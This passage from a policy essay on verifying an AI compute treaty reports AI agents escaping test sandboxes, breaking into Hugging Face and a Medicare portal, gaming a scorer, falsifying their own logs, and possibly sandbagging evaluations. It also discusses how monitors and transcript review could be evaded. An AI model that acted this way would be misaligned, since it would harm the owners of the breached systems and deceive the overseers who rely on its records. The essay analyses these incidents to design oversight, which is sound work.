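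The result also depends on the starting probability, which nobody can measure for a treaty that does not exist. With five independent reports and no denials, a starting probability of 0.1% would rise to about 20%, and one of 5% to about 93%. An inspectorate should therefore use such figures mainly to decide where to look next. Even if 71% were exactly right, nearly three in ten companies with the same five reports would be innocent, so the reports would justify demanding the training log but not accusing the company of breaking the agreement.

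## Violations that leave no human witness

Comparing many employees' accounts can reveal a violation only if some of them saw signs of it. An inspectorate may hear nothing about a violation for three reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Situation | Example | What the inspectorate can do |
|---|---|---|
| People see the act but don't understand it | A technician repairs chips for a run that should have ended | Ask for facts and compare them with the declaration |
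| Everyone who sees the act wants to hide it | Six loyal officials operate a small secret site | Offer rewards and protection, or look for physical traces |
| Nobody sees the act | An AI system opens a forbidden file overnight, and no one reads the record | Obtain the record and examine it |

Better interviews would not help detect a violation that nobody saw, and would help little if only a few accomplices were involved and no contractor, auditor or colleague came near their work.

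### Research that fits on eight chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits research that advances AI toward superintelligence, however few chips it takes. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute such research has used. He cataloged 36 improvements to pretraining (the first stage of a language model's training) adopted by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. Limiting researchers to eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of these improvements.

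The table gives five of his examples. The times assume 40% utilization, as in the reference case.

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP used in the experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0×10^18 | 47 minutes |
| AdamW | Adjusts a model's parameters during training | 1.8×10^19 | 1.5 hours |
| Transformer | The basic design of most language models | 4.0×10^19 | 3.5 hours |
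| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a model within a stable range | 1.4×10^20 | 12 hours |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a costly step in the Transformer | 6.2×10^20 | 54 hours |

Eight H100s fit in one server and draw about as much power as nine or ten American homes. Scher calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, so a researcher could break the research rules on chips they lawfully own, at an address inspectors have no reason to visit.

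But Barnett measured only compute, not how many people did the work. The six innovations he gives as examples each came from a paper with at least two authors, so lone researchers may be less common than the small clusters suggest. His figures also leave out failed experiments, work inside closed laboratories and improvements to later stages of training, so they understate how much compute the researchers used, although he notes that people working under a compute cap could use less.

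Some innovations need many chips but little total compute. Developing ZeRO, a way of dividing a training job's memory among chips, took a negligible number of operations but used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A cap on FLOP would not have affected this work, but the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would have forced it into a monitored facility.

Research on a handful of chips may also become less productive. Barnett found that the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used a negligible amount. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A site that size is still too small for satellites to find reliably, but somebody has to install the chips and pay for a megawatt of power. Barnett thinks strict caps could push researchers toward ideas that need less compute to develop, so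 the trends might not continue under an agreement.

Researchers may also need a much larger cluster to learn whether an idea works. Scher cites industry practitioners who say that many ideas that succeed in small experiments do poorly in large ones. He therefore proposes that inspectors, or their software, review the training code on monitored clusters for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. This review could expose secret research once someone used it, even if nobody had witnessed it. The review would fail if the violator also trained the final model at a secret site.

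Before then, the only evidence may be notes, code and experiment logs on the researcher's own computer. Scher expects such records to exist because research is difficult and writing things down helps. But inspectors need a suspect before they can search for these records, and he estimates that tens of thousands of people have enough skill for their research to matter.

Unseen research can also reduce the number of witnesses to a later violation. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.7×10^24. A thousand chips, few enough for one small crew to install, could train it in 107 days instead of eight years. The threefold rate comes from years of unrestricted research, so it would presumably be lower under an agreement.

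### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

AI systems can also do things that no employee follows. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a programming environment, to carry out a task in many steps. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing the agents' hacking ability in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them. The agents got out while trying to score well on the test.

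They had been leaving each other messages since May through an internal service meant to supply them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they gained access to Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's staff had noticed some of this activity.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
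| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, which responders traced to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service | Staff took the service offline and closed several gaps; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests linked to the test | Staff stopped the test and investigated |

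People saw the early stages without understanding them. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know on 5 July that the message board existed or realize how significant the agents' communication was. No employee appears to have noticed the attack itself as it happened. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

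Records held by the two companies linked the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored with a third company. While responding to and investigating the attack, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began, without a confession or a tip.

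### Eight weeks before anyone knew

An earlier intrusion went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 55 days later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it found the activity while reviewing earlier runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

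The Australian government didn't notice the breach either. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, and the prime minister said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The notice went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An inspectorate that relies on records would need someone to receive the findings and act on them.

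If an agent had started the reference run without permission and staff had learned of it after 55 days, the run would have been over the cap for almost four weeks. The comparison with the Medicare agent applies only to the delay, because a job on 100,000 chips appears on the screens of cluster operators and power technicians, whereas the Medicare agent could do its work with a few requests to a website. Agents are more likely to escape notice when they do something small, such as running a forbidden eight-chip experiment on a cluster of 100,000, using 0.008% of the chips.

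Neither incident was a treaty violation, and OpenAI says it intended neither. They show that agents can break their operator's rules for days or weeks before any employee understands what is happening, and that surviving records can reveal it afterwards. Neither incident shows that an agent would start a forbidden training run or falsify a declaration. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the hacking test. Based on its own check after the event, the company says its production review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

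The most important difference is that OpenAI wanted to know what its agents had done. A company that used agents to violate an agreement would have no reason to search its records and good reason to delete them. The agreement would therefore have to require companies to keep transcripts of what each agent read, wrote and did. Scher mentions a signed ledger of a developer's code, kept for later audit. If companies also had to send the inspectorate a daily hash of their transcripts, they could keep the contents private but could not later alter them undetected.

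### Who can read a billion transcripts

OpenAI reviewed millions of recorded runs for its report on the Hugging Face attack, and the review that uncovered the Medicare intrusion covered "billions", according to Information Age. One person would need about 83 working years to read a million transcripts at ten minutes each.

Random sampling works well for finding 40,000 undeclared chips among 100,000, but it is almost useless for finding rare violations in transcripts. If 100 of a billion transcripts contained a violation, an inspector who read 1,000 at random would have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding one. Software therefore has to screen the transcripts first. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have to check a million of them, which would take another 83 years of work.

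Outsiders read only a small part of the records on the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. A commenter on the report called the terms of access extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same powers as plane crash investigators.

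The investigators and the company described the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days working out how to make the scoring software accept it. An inspectorate might have to settle a question like this to decide whether a violation was deliberate, and detailed transcripts evidently aren't always enough to do so.

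Transcripts can also be false. OpenAI found that agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide that they had cheated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. Hashing a transcript would not help if the agent had falsified it before the company calculated the hash. Inspectors should therefore compare transcripts with records that the agent cannot reach, such as another company's network logs. OpenAI also reports that the agents were highly explicit about the deception in their written reasoning. Investigators would lose this evidence if future models reasoned in a form that people can't read.

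### Abilities nobody tested for

Suppose an agreement forbids releasing any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A developer that never thinks to test for this ability could break the rule without anyone knowing. A colleague may remember a manager cancelling a test, but would have no such decision to remember if nobody had thought of running one.

Developers cannot avoid the problem by predicting what a model will be able to do. Scher notes that the field has no strong basis for forecasting abilities from the compute, data and methods that go into a model, and that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a given model can do. Even a test with a reassuring result leaves room for doubt. A model that succeeds on 3% of attempts will fail 100 independent attempts in a row with a probability of

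0.97^100 ≈ 5%.

An evaluator who saw 100 failures therefore couldn't confidently rule out a success rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, a user who made 100 attempts would probably succeed at least once. The calculation also covers only the task the evaluator thought to test.

OpenAI designed its hacking test to measure whether a model could find and exploit a security flaw, but the test also revealed that agents could coordinate. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board, and many of them divided up the work of a real attack. OpenAI described the coordination as unexpected. If the agents had not shared a service, the same test might have produced a score for each model and no sign that they could work together.

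The best remaining evidence of an untested ability is the model itself. If developers must keep every version of their models, outsiders can test an old one when somebody thinks of a new danger. The model's size makes little difference, but the inspectorate must know that the model exists and be able to get access to it.

### Models that score lower than they could

Scher suggests that outsiders could also test models to detect secret training or research. If limits on compute and research are working, models should stop improving, so an unexplained rise in scores is a reason to investigate. This check can work even if nobody witnessed the violation, but it fails if the model does worse on the test than it could.

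A model may score low because evaluators gave it poor instructions or too few tools, or because it recognizes the test and holds back. In both cases the staff honestly report the score they got, so a colleague has no lie to expose. Scher warns that current tests are not robust to models that increasingly notice when they are being tested. He concludes that a score can show a need for investigation but can't provide definitive evidence.

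The Hugging Face agents tried to deceive the scoring software into giving them credit for work they had not done, which would overstate their ability. That makes it more plausible that a model could manipulate a test, but it is only indirect evidence that models hide abilities.

OpenAI's follow-up work is better evidence of how much the test setup matters. After the incident, the company measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during the hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software. These figures measure the model's tendencies, not its abilities, but an outsider who tested only the product could have honestly reported a far lower rate than the research setup produced.

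Outsiders can sometimes uncover a hidden ability by training the model briefly on similar tasks and testing it again. A sudden jump in the score suggests that the model could already do more than it had shown, although the extra training may have taught it something new. Outsiders who can only send the model questions cannot run this test, because it requires the model's files or a developer willing to do the training. The model's recorded reasoning may also reveal that it answered badly on purpose, if the decision appears there.

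### Small circles, and how far automation shrinks them

A violation may leave no usable witness if everyone who sees it is an accomplice. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a violator could use only a few vetted, closely watched people, but this works only if the violation is small. Six trusted people could deal with the faults on 1,000 chips, but not with the 47 faults a day expected on 100,000 chips.

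If each of the six had a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be about 6%. Their 1,000 chips would exceed the draft treaty's limit within a month but would take eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a strict agreement is much more vulnerable to violations by small groups than a lenient one is.

Instruments could replace the missing witness at a declared site, but they could miss small violations. Baker and colleagues think power meters and similar external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared compute. Suppose, for illustration, that sensors at a site with 100,000 chips measure its compute to within 5%. The work of 5,000 chips could then go unnoticed. Over 87 days, those chips would perform 1.5×10^25 FLOP, well below a cap of 10^26, but they would exceed a cap of 10^24 in about six days. Security features inside the chips could reduce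 the amount of compute that goes unnoticed if engineers made them reliable. At a hidden site, inspectors would have neither sensors nor chip logs.

AI systems could further reduce the number of people who might witness a violation by doing the work of engineers and researchers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, and that about 30,000 agents run at once. It also said that none of the work it had measured was fully autonomous. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and a 26% share of the work doesn't mean the company needs 26% fewer staff.

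Even if it did, the effect on reporting would be moderate. If each person has the 1% chance of reporting used before, cutting GPT-4's 85 core contributors by a quarter, to about 63, would lower the chance of at least one report from 57% to 47%. That chance would become very small only if automation replaced nearly everyone.

Baker and colleagues respond that some people would remain even if AI systems did all the engineering. An organization would still have leaders, builders and maintenance workers, and possibly staff who oversee the AI systems. This is a good argument for large sites, where people must wire the halls and replace chips, but it is less reassuring about whether those people would recognize a violation. The leaders would probably have ordered it, and builders and maintenance workers would rarely recognize it. Only the overseers would be likely to understand the work without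 having approved it, but with tens of thousands of agents running at once, they could read only a small part of it.

The argument hardly applies to research on a few chips. Scher points out that AI research currently needs both human experts and compute, but would need only compute if models became capable enough to do it alone. One person with eight chips and a capable model could then do the research without colleagues who might learn of it. However, Scher notes that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, which would help inspectors.

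### AI systems as informants

AI systems that replace engineers might also take over their role as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train all automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Such a system could do well on the four tests described earlier. It would have access to the logs of its own work and could understand them, the inspectorate could give it the declaration to compare them with, and it could attach the relevant records to its report.

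The agents in the Hugging Face attack had no such training. About 700 of the 1,200 took part, according to noze. One agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to participate, according to a passage quoted in the comments on the investigators' report. But refusing to take part is different from reporting the attack, and OpenAI traced it after an alert from a monitoring tool, not a message from an agent. Since OpenAI had not set the agents up as informants, we can infer little from their silence about how well a trained informant would perform.

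False alarms could be a serious problem. If each of 30,000 agents wrongly reported a violation once in 10,000 hours of work, the inspectorate would receive three false reports an hour, or 72 a day. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistake, so a thousand matching reports from them might deserve little more weight than one.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the violator could remove the training or never carry it out, but they reply that people would have to do this and could then report it. This is correct but offers only limited reassurance, because removing the behavior might take only one or two engineers, whom the violator would choose for their loyalty. Those engineers would at least know that they were disabling a safeguard, so they could hardly believe the work was innocent, as a technician replacing cables might.

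An inspectorate could make the reporting behavior harder to remove by checking which models run on declared chips. Scher proposes a list of approved models, which inspectors could enforce by comparing the hash of each running model with the hash of the version they had tested. A model without the reporting behavior would not match. He warns that this would require a reliable way to prove which model a chip is running, and that the closest precedent, technology meant to prevent unauthorized copying of films and music, has a poor record. A company could also leave the model unchanged and block its messages, so the model would need a channel to the inspectorate that the company could not secretly cut off.

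A separate monitoring system might be more dependable than relying on AI agents to report themselves and each other. Scher suggests that AI reviewers could screen a developer's code and research documents and tell inspectors only whether they had found a possible violation, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the reviewers received all of the developer's work and that nobody had tricked them. A violator running a secret site would not install these reviewers or a model that reports violations.
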